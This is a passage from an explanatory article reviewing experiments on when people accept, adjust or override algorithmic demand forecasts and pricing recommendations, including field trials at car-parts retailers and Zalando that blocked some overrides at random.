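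*Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, advises employers to start by helping staff understand their strengths and weaknesses. The experiment didn't test this, though the advice may be good. The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI, not calibration, and well-calibrated people may differ from others in ways that training wouldn't change. To test the advice, an employer could train a random half of its staff and compare how much each half gains from the AI.

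### Three ways to run an inventory

The classroom inventory game in which Baek and colleagues found synergy also tested who should have the final say. Each participant managed three fashion products, one under each of the three arrangements that involve a person. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random. For comparison, they ran the ordering formula and the language model on the same products without a person.

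| Arrangement | Who sets the order | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | Formula | 0.376 |
| Formula advises the person | Person | 0.466 |
| Formula advises the language model | Language model | 0.482 |
| Same, with a person's guidance every four periods | Language model | 0.464 |
| Formula and language model advise the person | Person | 0.534 |

Scores are again shares of the ideal profit. Players did best when they saw both recommendations and set the order themselves. When they could only send the language model occasional written guidance, the score was about 0.07 lower, which was no better than the model's score without them.

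This is evidence that the final human decision does not cause every failure of synergy. Players with the formula were almost as good as the language model, so there was little risk that they would make its results much worse. They also made useful changes, such as ordering fewer blazers in summer and more before autumn. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model, or a better way of giving it guidance, could reverse the result.

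For each product, they measured the group's gain as the average of players who had both the formula and the language model, minus the average of the language model or of players with only the formula, whichever was better. Across the three products the difference was 0.050, a gain of about 10%. Such a gain can arise without synergy in any individual, as their example of weak and strong managers showed.

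Measuring individual gains is harder, because a player who repeats a product already knows the demand. Baek and colleagues therefore compared whole groups. They took the scores of players without the language model and raised any score below the model's own to match it. Suppose 20% of these adjusted scores are above 0.50, while 55% of players with the model score above 0.50. Even if the 55% includes all of the 20% for whom the better of the two solo scores would be above 0.50, the other 35% must have done better with the model than either they or it would have done alone.

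The researchers looked for the score at which this difference was largest, which gave minimum shares of 60% for a swimwear product, 30% for a blazer and 36% for a pair of trousers. But the largest difference between two samples can't be negative, and with only about 21 players in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 10 or 20 points. The swimwear result is hard to explain by chance, but the other two are less certain.

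The average gain per person was also smaller than the group gain. It was 0.048 for the swimwear, −0.012 for the blazer and 0.022 for the trousers, and only the swimwear gain was clearly different from zero. The three average 0.019, less than half of the group gain of 0.050. The rest is what the group would gain if weak players followed the language model and strong players relied on themselves. On the blazer, the language model did at least as well as 70% of the players who had only the formula. As in the 2024 meta-analysis, people could add less when the AI was stronger.

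### From short tasks to companies

In the 2024 meta-analysis, 164 of the 370 comparisons came from experiments on crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. *AutoAnalysis* finds that crowdworkers gain less from AI than other participants do, so these experiments may underestimate what a company's own staff would gain. But an experiment that offers a $5 bonus can't reproduce the pressures on a manager who has to explain an empty shelf, or who worries that the software will make the job unnecessary.

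Short experiments also give people little chance to learn how good an AI is. Caplin and colleagues' participants finished in about half an hour and never found out which answers were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. A one-day experiment would have measured only the early rejection rate. The drop doesn't prove that the radiologists became more accurate, since they may have learned the AI's strengths or got used to agreeing with it. Patients' death rate didn't change.

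The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period, while the time per scan stayed about the same. The AI may not have caused the increase, but an experiment that gives everyone a fixed set of cases can't detect such a change. A company might accept an AI that doesn't improve accuracy if it lets the same staff handle much more work.

Participants in the age-guessing task, like those in the Kickstarter contest, had no private information. The radiologists gained from having the clinical history, which suggests that the value of keeping people involved will depend partly on how often they have comparable information about a shop or a customer.

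Learning was also easier in the inventory game than in a real shop, because players saw the full demand for a product even after it sold out.

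## Experiments on why people accept, adjust or reject a forecast

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They may have distrusted the AI or trusted themselves too much. This matters to employers because evidence that the AI is accurate may reassure a manager who distrusts it but do little for one who is sure they know better. Psychologists have tried to separate these causes with simpler tasks, often by keeping the forecasts the same and changing only what people know about them.

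### Seeing the model make mistakes

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played a university admissions officer. They used eight facts about each MBA student, such as test scores and work experience, to predict the student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

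Some participants first made practice forecasts for 15 students and learned the true results. Others saw the model's 15 forecasts and the results, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. This included the group who had seen their own forecasts as well, although the model missed by 23.1 percentiles on average and they missed by 26.7. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the model did better for 83% of them.

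Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among those who had seen neither set of forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in their own forecasts fell less after they saw their own errors, from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

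The effect was smaller in another task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice the model's. Judging by the published test statistics, seeing both sets of forecasts cut the share choosing the model by about 15 percentage points in the larger airline study, compared with about 40 in the MBA study. The model's bigger lead in the airline task may explain the difference, but the participants and the pay also differed. The stakes were low in both studies. On average, an MBA participant would have earned $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own.

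### The same advice from people or from an algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, saw advice and could then revise the estimate. The weight on advice is how far a person moves toward the advice, as a share of the gap between it and their first estimate. Someone who guesses 140 pounds, sees advice of 160 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

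Researchers gave everyone in an experiment the same advice, but told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.

| Task | People | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
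| Predicting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, with a $100 prize to encourage accuracy. On average, the researchers expected participants to give more weight to the advice from people.

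But people can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use too little of it. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. The best policy was to give the person's advice a weight of roughly 0.5, which means moving halfway towards it, and the algorithm's a weight of roughly 1, which means adopting it fully. Participants gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they fell short by 0.26 with the person and by 0.66 with the algorithm.

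### How the two findings fit together

Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm's track record. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts also preferred the model to human judgment or were about evenly split. The two sets of results are therefore consistent on first impressions, but only Dietvorst and colleagues tested what happens after people see the model make mistakes.

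Whether people use an algorithm's forecast also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone's past performance. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% of participants based their pay on the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. They were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but more confident in themselves than in a stranger. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a fact-checking experiment. People responded too little to AI mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy, and less because they underestimated the AI's.

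Overconfidence can't explain everything, though. In their last study, Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose between the model's forecasts and another person's, and seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose the model.

Experience can make people less willing to take advice of any kind. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 people recruited online and 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the online group was more accurate when it came from an algorithm, because it used the advice more.

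This is weak evidence that ignoring algorithms makes professionals less accurate, because the accuracy scores rest on only three forecasting questions. One asked whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016. The advice put the chance at 12%, but a government did so two days before the deadline, so anyone who ignored the advice probably scored better on that question. Calling these professionals averse to algorithms is also misleading, since they discounted human advice too.

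A store manager who receives a daily demand forecast has three things in common with the people who used algorithms least: the manager sees the software's misses every week, compares its forecast with their own, and has years of experience. Preferences measured before people have used a system may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will still follow it after six months.

### Letting people change the forecast a little

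People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; published in *Management Science* in 2018). Participants predicted high school students' percentiles on a maths test, and the researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could change only 10 of the 20 forecasts, but by any amount.

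A second study, with 816 people, varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how much the adjustments would reduce accuracy if they were random and unrelated to the model's errors.

| Permitted change | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it | Model's average error after random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0 | 17.5 |
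| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 | 17.6 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 | 17.7 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 | 18.2 |

Letting participants change the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles raised its use by 21 percentage points, though a change that small hardly matters when the forecast misses by 17.5 percentiles. Even if every adjustment had made the forecast worse, the average error would have grown by at most 1.33 percentiles, the average size of the adjustments. People who gave up on the model lost far more accuracy. Participants who could adjust the model therefore made smaller errors overall and earned more than those who had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all.

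Letting people adjust the forecast helped in these studies because many people would otherwise have abandoned the model. A company that can place orders automatically doesn't face that choice, so a bad adjustment still leaves it worse off. Allowing adjustments may be worthwhile to keep the manager's goodwill if the manager also has to carry out the plan.

Forecasts lose more accuracy when people can adjust them without limit. In the first study, participants who could use the model as they liked moved its forecasts by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 4.7 among those who chose the model and could move its forecasts by at most 10. By the same rough calculation, random changes of 8.2 would raise the average error to 19.3. A third study, with 818 people, tested how participants responded after using the model and learning how well they had done. Those who had been free to adjust its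 forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose the model again than those who had to accept them. Those who had worked under a limit made better forecasts in the second round than those who had not.

In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them, so the desire to adjust isn't limited to algorithms.

None of these participants knew anything about the students that the model didn't, so a small limit on adjustments was a good safeguard. In a shop, such a limit could do harm. If a manager knows that a football match will bring in 40 extra customers for chilled meals but can raise the order by only 5, they can't make full use of that knowledge.

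### Using the same weight every time

A manager who is fully free to adjust a forecast may still make poor use of knowledge the algorithm lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) proposes that people use "naïve advice weighting", in which they combine their own forecast with the algorithm's using the same weights every time, whether or not they know something extra.

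Suppose the software correctly forecasts 100 meals for an ordinary Friday, and the manager tends to guess 10 too many. The manager also knows that a match adds 40 meals, but the software's forecast doesn't account for this.

| | Ordinary Friday | Match Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Software's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 110 | 150 |
| Halfway between them | 105 | 125 |
| Software's forecast plus the effect of the match | 100 | 140 |

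A manager who splits the difference between the two forecasts orders 5 meals too many on the ordinary Friday, when they have no private information, and 15 too few on the match Friday, when they do. No fixed weight is right on both days, because the manager's own forecast should get a weight of zero on the ordinary Friday and 0.8 on the match Friday. Using 0.8 every week would put the ordinary Friday's forecast at 108 meals, which is 8 too many.

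In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues had people predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using a constant weight, which increased their errors by 20 to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This reduced errors by 25%, because people could better judge when they had something to add. In a third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards changing the algorithm's forecast only to account for facts it lacked, which reduced errors by 34%.

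This changes what a company should look for in its override records. A manager who overrides half of all forecasts by a moderate amount may look balanced but could be making both mistakes at once. Telling managers what data the software uses is much easier than explaining how a neural network works. The instruction to adjust only for missing facts is harder to follow in a real shop, where a manager may not know whether last month's sales figures already reflect a competitor's closure.

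*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the age-guessing experiment mentioned earlier, is consistent with constant weighting except when the AI confirms a firm opinion. Its 377 participants changed their minds most when the AI contradicted a firm opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one, but a bigger change doesn't require a bigger weight. If people treat "more likely over 21" as roughly a 70% chance and always move a third of the way towards it, someone who starts at 10% moves by 20 points and someone who starts at 40% moves by only 10. Rules that move beliefs part of the way towards the recommendation predicted the participants' answers better than a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. However, a strictly constant weight would also make someone already 95% sure that a face was over 21 drop towards 70% when the AI agreed, and this didn't happen.

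### When planners know the forecast comes from AI

Most of these experiments used simple statistical models. When a company replaces such a model with a system it calls AI, planners may behave differently even if the accuracy stays the same. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that moved from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system.

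A system's performance had the largest effect on how planners adjusted its forecasts. They lowered forecasts from systems that had been forecasting too high and raised forecasts from systems that had been forecasting too low. When a system performed poorly, they made larger corrections if they believed it was AI. McKinley and colleagues' explanation is that people expect more of AI because they associate it with huge amounts of data and complex methods, so they react more strongly when its forecasts are wrong.

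The laboratory experiments are better evidence of the label's effect than the retailer's data, because the retailer changed its forecasting method and the label together. Planners may have reacted to unfamiliar patterns of error as well as to the word "AI". McKinley and colleagues also report only the direction of the effect, so a retailer can't tell from their account whether the label leads to a noticeable loss of stock.

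Planners also made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. Planners who see a forecast every week have a chance to regain confidence in the model, unlike the participants in the 2015 studies, who had to choose once after a few practice forecasts. But a company that introduces an AI system before it works well may suffer both from the system's errors and from the strong corrections that planners keep making until they notice the improvement.

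### Getting a second opinion from another AI

An employee who doubts the company's forecast can now ask ChatGPT or another assistant for a different one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studied this with 69 people who played the City Manager Game in a university course. Players made a forecast, such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, received advice and then gave a final forecast. The researchers presented the advice as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", an outside "personal AI" or a human expert, but they had written all of it beforehand.

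When players saw advice from both AIs, they used both. In their final forecasts, they gave a weight of about 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise AI and 0.28 to the personal AI. When they saw only one source, they gave the enterprise AI 0.65 and the personal AI and the human expert 0.55 each. This isn't good evidence that they trusted the enterprise AI most, because each source came with different tasks and the estimates are imprecise. When the weights are calculated separately for each player and then averaged, the enterprise AI has the lowest weight, at 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert.

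A small inconvenience kept many players from consulting the personal AI. In some rounds, they had to type a code within a time limit to see its advice. They obtained the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code. Part of that drop came from players who tried to enter the code but failed. Of the 69 players, 20 never obtained the advice in ten rounds that required a code, while three obtained it every time.

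Suppose the company's system and the manager both expect 100 meals, and the manager's assistant suggests 120. With the weights from the game, the manager will settle on about 106. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the company could offset this by displaying about 85 instead of 100. But if the manager doesn't consult the assistant that day, a display of 85 will pull the final forecast down to about 90. The company's average loss in the model is therefore greatest when the company is least sure what the manager will do. With the game's weights, that happens when the manager consults the assistant about 58% of the time.

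The researchers tried a simple version of this policy. They made the enterprise AI's advice miss the true answer by as much as the personal AI's did, but in the opposite direction. Players' average error was 24.9 with this advice and 30.3 without the offset, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The test also favored the policy, because the researchers calculated the offset from the true outcome, which no company knows beforehand. A planner who discovered that the software had shown false numbers would have good reason to stop using it, so it would be safer for the company to ask which other forecasts the planner had seen.

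### What happens to people who override

So far the participants have had little to gain or lose beyond a small bonus for accuracy, though even that can matter. In *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, a price-estimation experiment with almost 1,500 people, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues found that people with financial incentives relied more on an algorithm's advice than people on fixed pay did. Some older experiments found the reverse, apparently because the prospect of a reward encouraged people to work hard on their own answers instead of using the better one they were given.

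In most jobs, though, a boss judges the decision and may care how the employee reached it. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions* describes an experiment on this by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam. Workers received an AI's recommendation and could follow it or use their own judgment. Managers then reviewed the results and set bonuses, paying less to workers who had overridden the AI, even when doing so led to a better decision. According to TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, these workers had also put in more effort. The researchers conclude that fear of punishment leads employees to rely too much on AI and ignore their own expertise.

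A small penalty for overriding a forecast can change behaviour considerably. Suppose a planner's bonus rises by $10 when an override improves the order and falls by $10 when it makes the order worse. The planner gains on average from any override that is more than 50% likely to improve the order. If the boss also deducts $5 for every override, the planner gains on average only from those more than 75% likely to improve it.

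A higher threshold for overriding could help the company. Grove and Meehl recommended one, and people who override too freely would make fewer mistakes under it. A planner who is 95% sure that a shipment has gone missing would still override. The greater danger is that planners stop looking for such facts. Phoning the depot or checking the local fixtures takes time, and planners have less reason to do it if acting on what they learn will cost them part of their bonus. Applying the deduction only to unsuccessful overrides would discourage careless changes without punishing good ones, but many deductions would still depend on luck.

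Concern for reputation can also push people the other way. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who forecast with the help of an algorithm. Skilled workers have better information than the algorithm and should sometimes override it, while less skilled workers should always follow it. Overriding therefore becomes a sign of skill, and less skilled workers who never do it reveal their lack of skill. To protect their reputations, they override the algorithm even when it is better. Evidence of its accuracy wouldn't stop them, because they already believe it is accurate.

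Blame for visible failures can have a similar effect. Customers and area managers notice an empty shelf, but waste may appear only as a line in a monthly report. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 meals and a missing meal costs the company three times as much as a leftover one. As in the earlier example, the company should order enough to meet demand three times in four, which here is 110 meals. If blame makes a missing meal feel nine times as bad as a leftover one, the manager will want to meet demand nine times in ten and order 116. The manager may therefore override the software's recommendation every Friday even while agreeing with its forecast.

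What the boss can see largely determines whether such pressures make managers defer too much or override too much. Managers have a reason to accept bad recommendations if the boss gets a weekly list of overrides without the reasons for them, and to order more than a good recommendation calls for if the boss hears only about empty shelves. If the boss sees both, a manager may accept the software's number for most products and order extra of the few that customers complain about.

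## Field experiments that allow or block human overrides

A company can measure how much its managers' overrides help or hurt by ignoring some of them at random and comparing the results. It can't tell from the number of overrides whether managers defer too much or too little. Companies that sell car parts, clothes and consumer goods have run such experiments on their own products. Overrides helped in some experiments and did harm in others.

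### What random blocking can measure

When a manager cuts the price of a coat from the software's €100 to €70, the company learns how many coats sell at €70 but not how many would have sold at €100. Comparing it with coats the manager left alone doesn't help, because managers tend to discount coats that are selling badly. Suppose slow-selling coats earn €200 a week at the software's price and €300 at the manager's, while popular coats, which the manager leaves alone, earn €500. Overrides then seem to lose money, because coats with an override earn €300 and coats without one earn €500. If the company blocked the override for a random half of the slow-selling coats, it would see that they earn €200 without it and €300 with it.

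Accuracy is easier to judge from records than earnings are, because a company that keeps both the software's forecast and the manager's can compare each with actual sales. But a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to higher earnings, and only an experiment shows what the rejected decision would have earned.

These experiments compare the AI alone with the AI and people together. Most have no group of people working without the AI, so they can't show whether people decide better with it than without it (augmentation). A company that already has the software mainly needs to know whether people improve on its output, and randomly blocking overrides measures that directly.

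If managers don't know that the company is ignoring some of their overrides, they keep working as usual, and the difference in profit reflects the overrides themselves. That difference doesn't include the cost of the managers' time or show whether they would put less effort into their overrides if they knew.

### Two experiments with car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, worked with a car-parts retailer whose software flags products that a store should stop stocking. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains that choosing what to stock is difficult because a car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, a store turns over its stock only about once a year, and customers whose cars won't start don't wait for a back order.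 The software forecasts demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The company's buyers, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of the removals the software recommended.

For each part that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores, the company followed the software in a random 15% of those stores and the buyers in the rest. This let the researchers compare the same part across stores over the same 12 months. The buyers' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77%. But for growth-stage parts, which were still new to the market, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The losses came from mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority of parts.

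The average effect of overrides therefore depends on the mix of products. For example, if growth-stage parts would bring in 5% of profit without overrides, then overrides on all other parts must have cut the profit from those parts by about 7.3% to produce the overall loss. If both effects stayed the same, the growth-stage parts' share would have to be about 24% for overrides to break even overall.

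Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did well on new parts because of what they heard from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealers usually do the repairs, so an independent retailer has few sales to forecast from. The manufacturers also supply the dealers and know which parts are already selling. Interviews confirmed that buyers and suppliers often talk about this, but the experiment didn't test whether those conversations led to the better overrides. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports a similar advantage on new products, based on a car-parts retailer's records rather than an experiment.

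Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found the opposite average effect in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. At an American car-parts chain, 24 merchants, who do the same job as the buyers, could change the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone. Neither retailer's name is public. According to George Mason University, Kesavan and Kushwaha were planning further experiments with the first retailer, so the two could be the same company.

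| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What people could change | Whether a store kept a part that the software would remove | The demand forecast that went into the algorithm |
| Parts covered | Parts flagged for removal | Parts being added to stores as well as removed |
| Random assignment | Stores, separately for each part | Parts |
| Effect of human changes on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
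| Effect on new parts | Gain | Gain |
| Effect on established parts | Loss | Gain on high earners, no clear effect on the rest |

### How the merchants improved the forecasts

The 2025 experiment also recorded forecast errors, which show how the merchants' changes worked. Write e for the algorithm's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and c for the merchant's change to the forecast. The new error is e + c, and its variance is

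var(e) + var(c) + 2cov(e, c)

The covariance, cov(e, c), is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. Their changes reduce the variance only if the covariance is below −var(c)/2. If it is above that, the changes add more noise than useful information.

In the experiment, the merchants' changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065 with the original forecast error, so the variance of the error fell by 1,768. If the covariance had been −1,000, the merchants would still usually have moved forecasts in the right direction, but the variance of the error would have risen by 361. Private information therefore doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The merchants' average change was only 0.32, so they weren't just correcting a forecast that was always too high or too low.

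The improvement was concentrated in new parts, where the average squared error (adjusted for the number of stores) fell from 5.98 to 2.35. The error hardly changed for established parts.

### Why the two results have opposite signs

The life cycle can't be the whole explanation. Only 521 of the 17,476 parts in the 2025 experiment, about 3%, were in the growth stage. If about half of the established parts were high earners, Kesavan and colleagues' figures imply that established parts produced roughly 70% of the total gain. So the merchants' changes would probably have raised profit even without any new parts.

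The parts' profitability explains more. Kesavan and colleagues ranked all parts by the previous year's gross profit, the number sold times the margin on each. The table gives the average effect of human changes on profit, in standard deviations.

| Parts, ranked by gross profit | Share of all gross profit | Effect of human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 4% | −0.014 |
| 50–70% | 5% | 0.010 |
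| 70–80% | 8% | 0.071 |
| 80–90% | 21% | 0.233 |
| Top 10% | 62% | 0.495 |

An experiment on only the lower half of these parts would have suggested that human changes slightly reduce profit. The 2020 experiment covered parts that the software had flagged as underperforming, so it probably included many low earners. That mix of parts could produce a loss even if the buyers in 2020 were as skilled as the merchants in 2025.

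The pattern arises partly because high earners offer more profit to gain or lose, and partly because the merchants' changes made the forecasts for those parts more accurate. The changes reduced the average squared error on the higher-earning half of the parts from 2.55 to 1.81. On the lower-earning half, the error rose from 2.18 to 2.69, though that increase could be due to chance. Kesavan and colleagues suggest that merchants are more motivated to get the valuable parts right. The merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established parts among both high and low earners, but made somewhat larger changes for the high earners.

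The chain could have saved its merchants a lot of work by allowing changes only on the top 30% of parts by last year's gross profit. This would have captured about 107% of the total gain, because changes to some of the cheaper parts lost money. The 30% cut-off comes from an analysis done after the trial, so a new trial might find a different one. But a company could easily apply such a rule, because it knows last year's gross profit in advance.

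What people were allowed to change may matter just as much. In the 2020 study, buyers could only keep parts that the software recommended dropping, so if they were too attached to their products, every mistake left unwanted stock on the shelf. In the 2025 study, merchants could raise or lower a forecast, but the algorithm still made the stocking decisions. A merchant who has heard that a new brake pad is selling well knows something about demand, but not necessarily which of several thousand stores should stock it.

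Other experiments support this division of work. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises eight studies by Flicker (2025), in which a method that turned managers' forecasts into corrected estimates of demand did better than both the managers' own orders and an algorithm without their input. Nobody has compared overriding decisions with overriding forecasts in the same company. A retailer could do this by letting its buyers veto decisions on a random half of its parts and change only the forecasts on the other half.

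Supplier size is a weaker explanation for the difference between the experiments. In 2025, human changes helped more on parts from large suppliers, where merchants may hear more useful news. This could explain the difference only if the buyers in 2020 dealt mostly with small suppliers, but the two suppliers George Mason University names as examples, Bosch and Johnson Controls, are very large.

### Prices at Zalando

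*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) found both profitable and harmful pricing overrides at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked.

Each week, Zalando's software predicts how many units of each product will sell in each country at 15 possible discounts. An algorithm then chooses a discount between 0 and 70% to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target and other limits. The resulting price takes effect unless somebody changes it. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a bigger discount but not a higher price. Pricing managers in each country then approve or reject these proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products.

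Managers overrode about 7% of daily prices. The overridden prices brought in about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. Managers may have chosen products that would have earned little profit at any price, so this gap doesn't prove that the overrides were bad.

Zalando began with a cautious pilot. Huelden and colleagues used the demand forecasts to predict how each proposed override would affect the profit margin, and included only the half with the worst predicted effects. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries. They grouped similar products so that shoppers switching from one coat to another would be less likely to distort the comparison. Zalando then blocked all overrides in a random half of the groups for 15 days, without telling the category managers.

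The main experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. Zalando blocked every override on a random part of its range, regardless of the override's predicted quality. Managers proposed, and country teams approved, overrides for about 7% of product-country combinations.

The table shows how blocking changed the results for products with an override. In the main experiment, the researchers also split the overrides in half by how good their predictions were and compared the two halves.

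| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: worse half only | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Main experiment: all | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13% |
| Main experiment: worse half | +15% | −27% | −21% | +11% |
| Main experiment: better half | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

(Huelden and colleagues give the first two price changes as 30% and 14%, reading differences in logarithms as percentages.)

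The pilot's 237% looks so large partly because the products earned so little at the managers' prices. When the researchers split the products in two by predicted quality, one half lost money at those prices. Even so, the managers' heavy discounts clearly led Zalando to sell far more clothes but earn less from them.

In the main experiment, blocking all overrides clearly reduced sales and revenue of the affected products, but its effect on profit is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 29% fall to a 4% rise. A simpler comparison shows a 30% fall, but the products in the blocked group were already earning about 22% less before the experiment began, so blocking probably didn't cause most of that gap. Across Zalando's whole range, blocking reduced sales by 5.5%. Revenue and profit each fell by about 4%, but those falls could be due to chance.

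The average combines very different effects for good and bad overrides. Blocking the better half cut profit by 32%, with a confidence interval from −54% to −11%, so these overrides were almost certainly worth having. Blocking the worse half raised profit by 11%, which could be due to chance. In the pilot, blocking helped most on the overrides predicted to do worst. It still helped on the rest, though the gain was 58% smaller, so the predictions were useful for more than identifying a few extremely bad overrides.

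Both experiments ended within about two weeks, which may have made discounts look worse than they were. Managers often discount a style because the warehouse has too much of it. If blocking the discount cuts sales by 60%, the unsold clothes may need an even larger discount at the end of the season, after the experiment has ended. The 2020 car-parts experiment ran for a year, so this objection applies less to it.

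### One discount for every country

Zalando's algorithm sets a separate price in each country, while the category managers choose one discount for all countries. A category has about 39,000 products on average, so the managers don't have time to set discounts country by country. Suppose a coat costs Zalando €60 and sells as follows.

| | Coats sold at €100 | Profit | Coats sold at €80 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
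| Germany | 50 | €2,000 | 70 | €1,400 |
| Spain | 5 | €200 | 40 | €800 |

A manager who notices the unsold coats in Spain and cuts the price everywhere gains €600 in Spain but loses €600 in Germany, so the total stays at €2,200. The manager is right to lower the price in Spain, but would earn €2,800 by charging €80 there and €100 in Germany.

When Zalando blocked overrides, discounts for the same product varied more between countries, which shows that overrides had made them more uniform. The experiments don't show how much profit this uniformity cost, because no group of managers could set a different discount for each country. The profitable overrides were also uniform, so uniformity alone can't explain why other overrides reduced profit.

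### Filtering out harmful overrides

Zalando's software already forecasts demand at every discount, so the company could predict the effect of an override. It can calculate the expected profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's, rank all proposed overrides by the difference, and block those at the bottom. The rankings cover each product in each country, so in the example above the filter could block the discount in Germany and allow it in Spain.

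The pilot came closest to testing this policy, since it blocked only overrides that the filter would have rejected, and profit rose. The gain in the main experiment was smaller and less certain, which suggests that the benefit varies a lot. One likely reason is that the pilot blocked much deeper discounts. A company that adopted the filter would need to keep letting a random few of the rejected overrides through to find out whether the filter had stopped working.

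An algorithm can rate a manager's price above its own because, Huelden and colleagues suggest, safety limits restrict the prices it can set. These limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, protect the company against bad forecasts, but they can also rule out a bigger discount that the algorithm predicts would be more profitable. Category managers aren't bound by the same limits. When a manager proposes the bigger discount for independent reasons, the manager's judgement and the algorithm's prediction both support it.

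If this is right, some of the profit from good overrides came from escaping the limits rather than from knowledge of fashion. Zalando could test this by relaxing the limits for a random set of products without involving any managers. If profit rose as much as it did with the good overrides, the company could gain more from better limits than from more human review.

The filter is least reliable in broken-leg cases. Suppose a manager knows that a style of boot has suddenly gone out of fashion, but the sales data don't show it yet. The software expects the boots to sell well at full price, so it predicts that a discount will lose money, and the filter blocks the discount. The software misjudges the override because it lacks the information that prompted it. A company could let managers appeal by naming a specific fact, and then check how often those facts mattered.

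### When people did worse on new products

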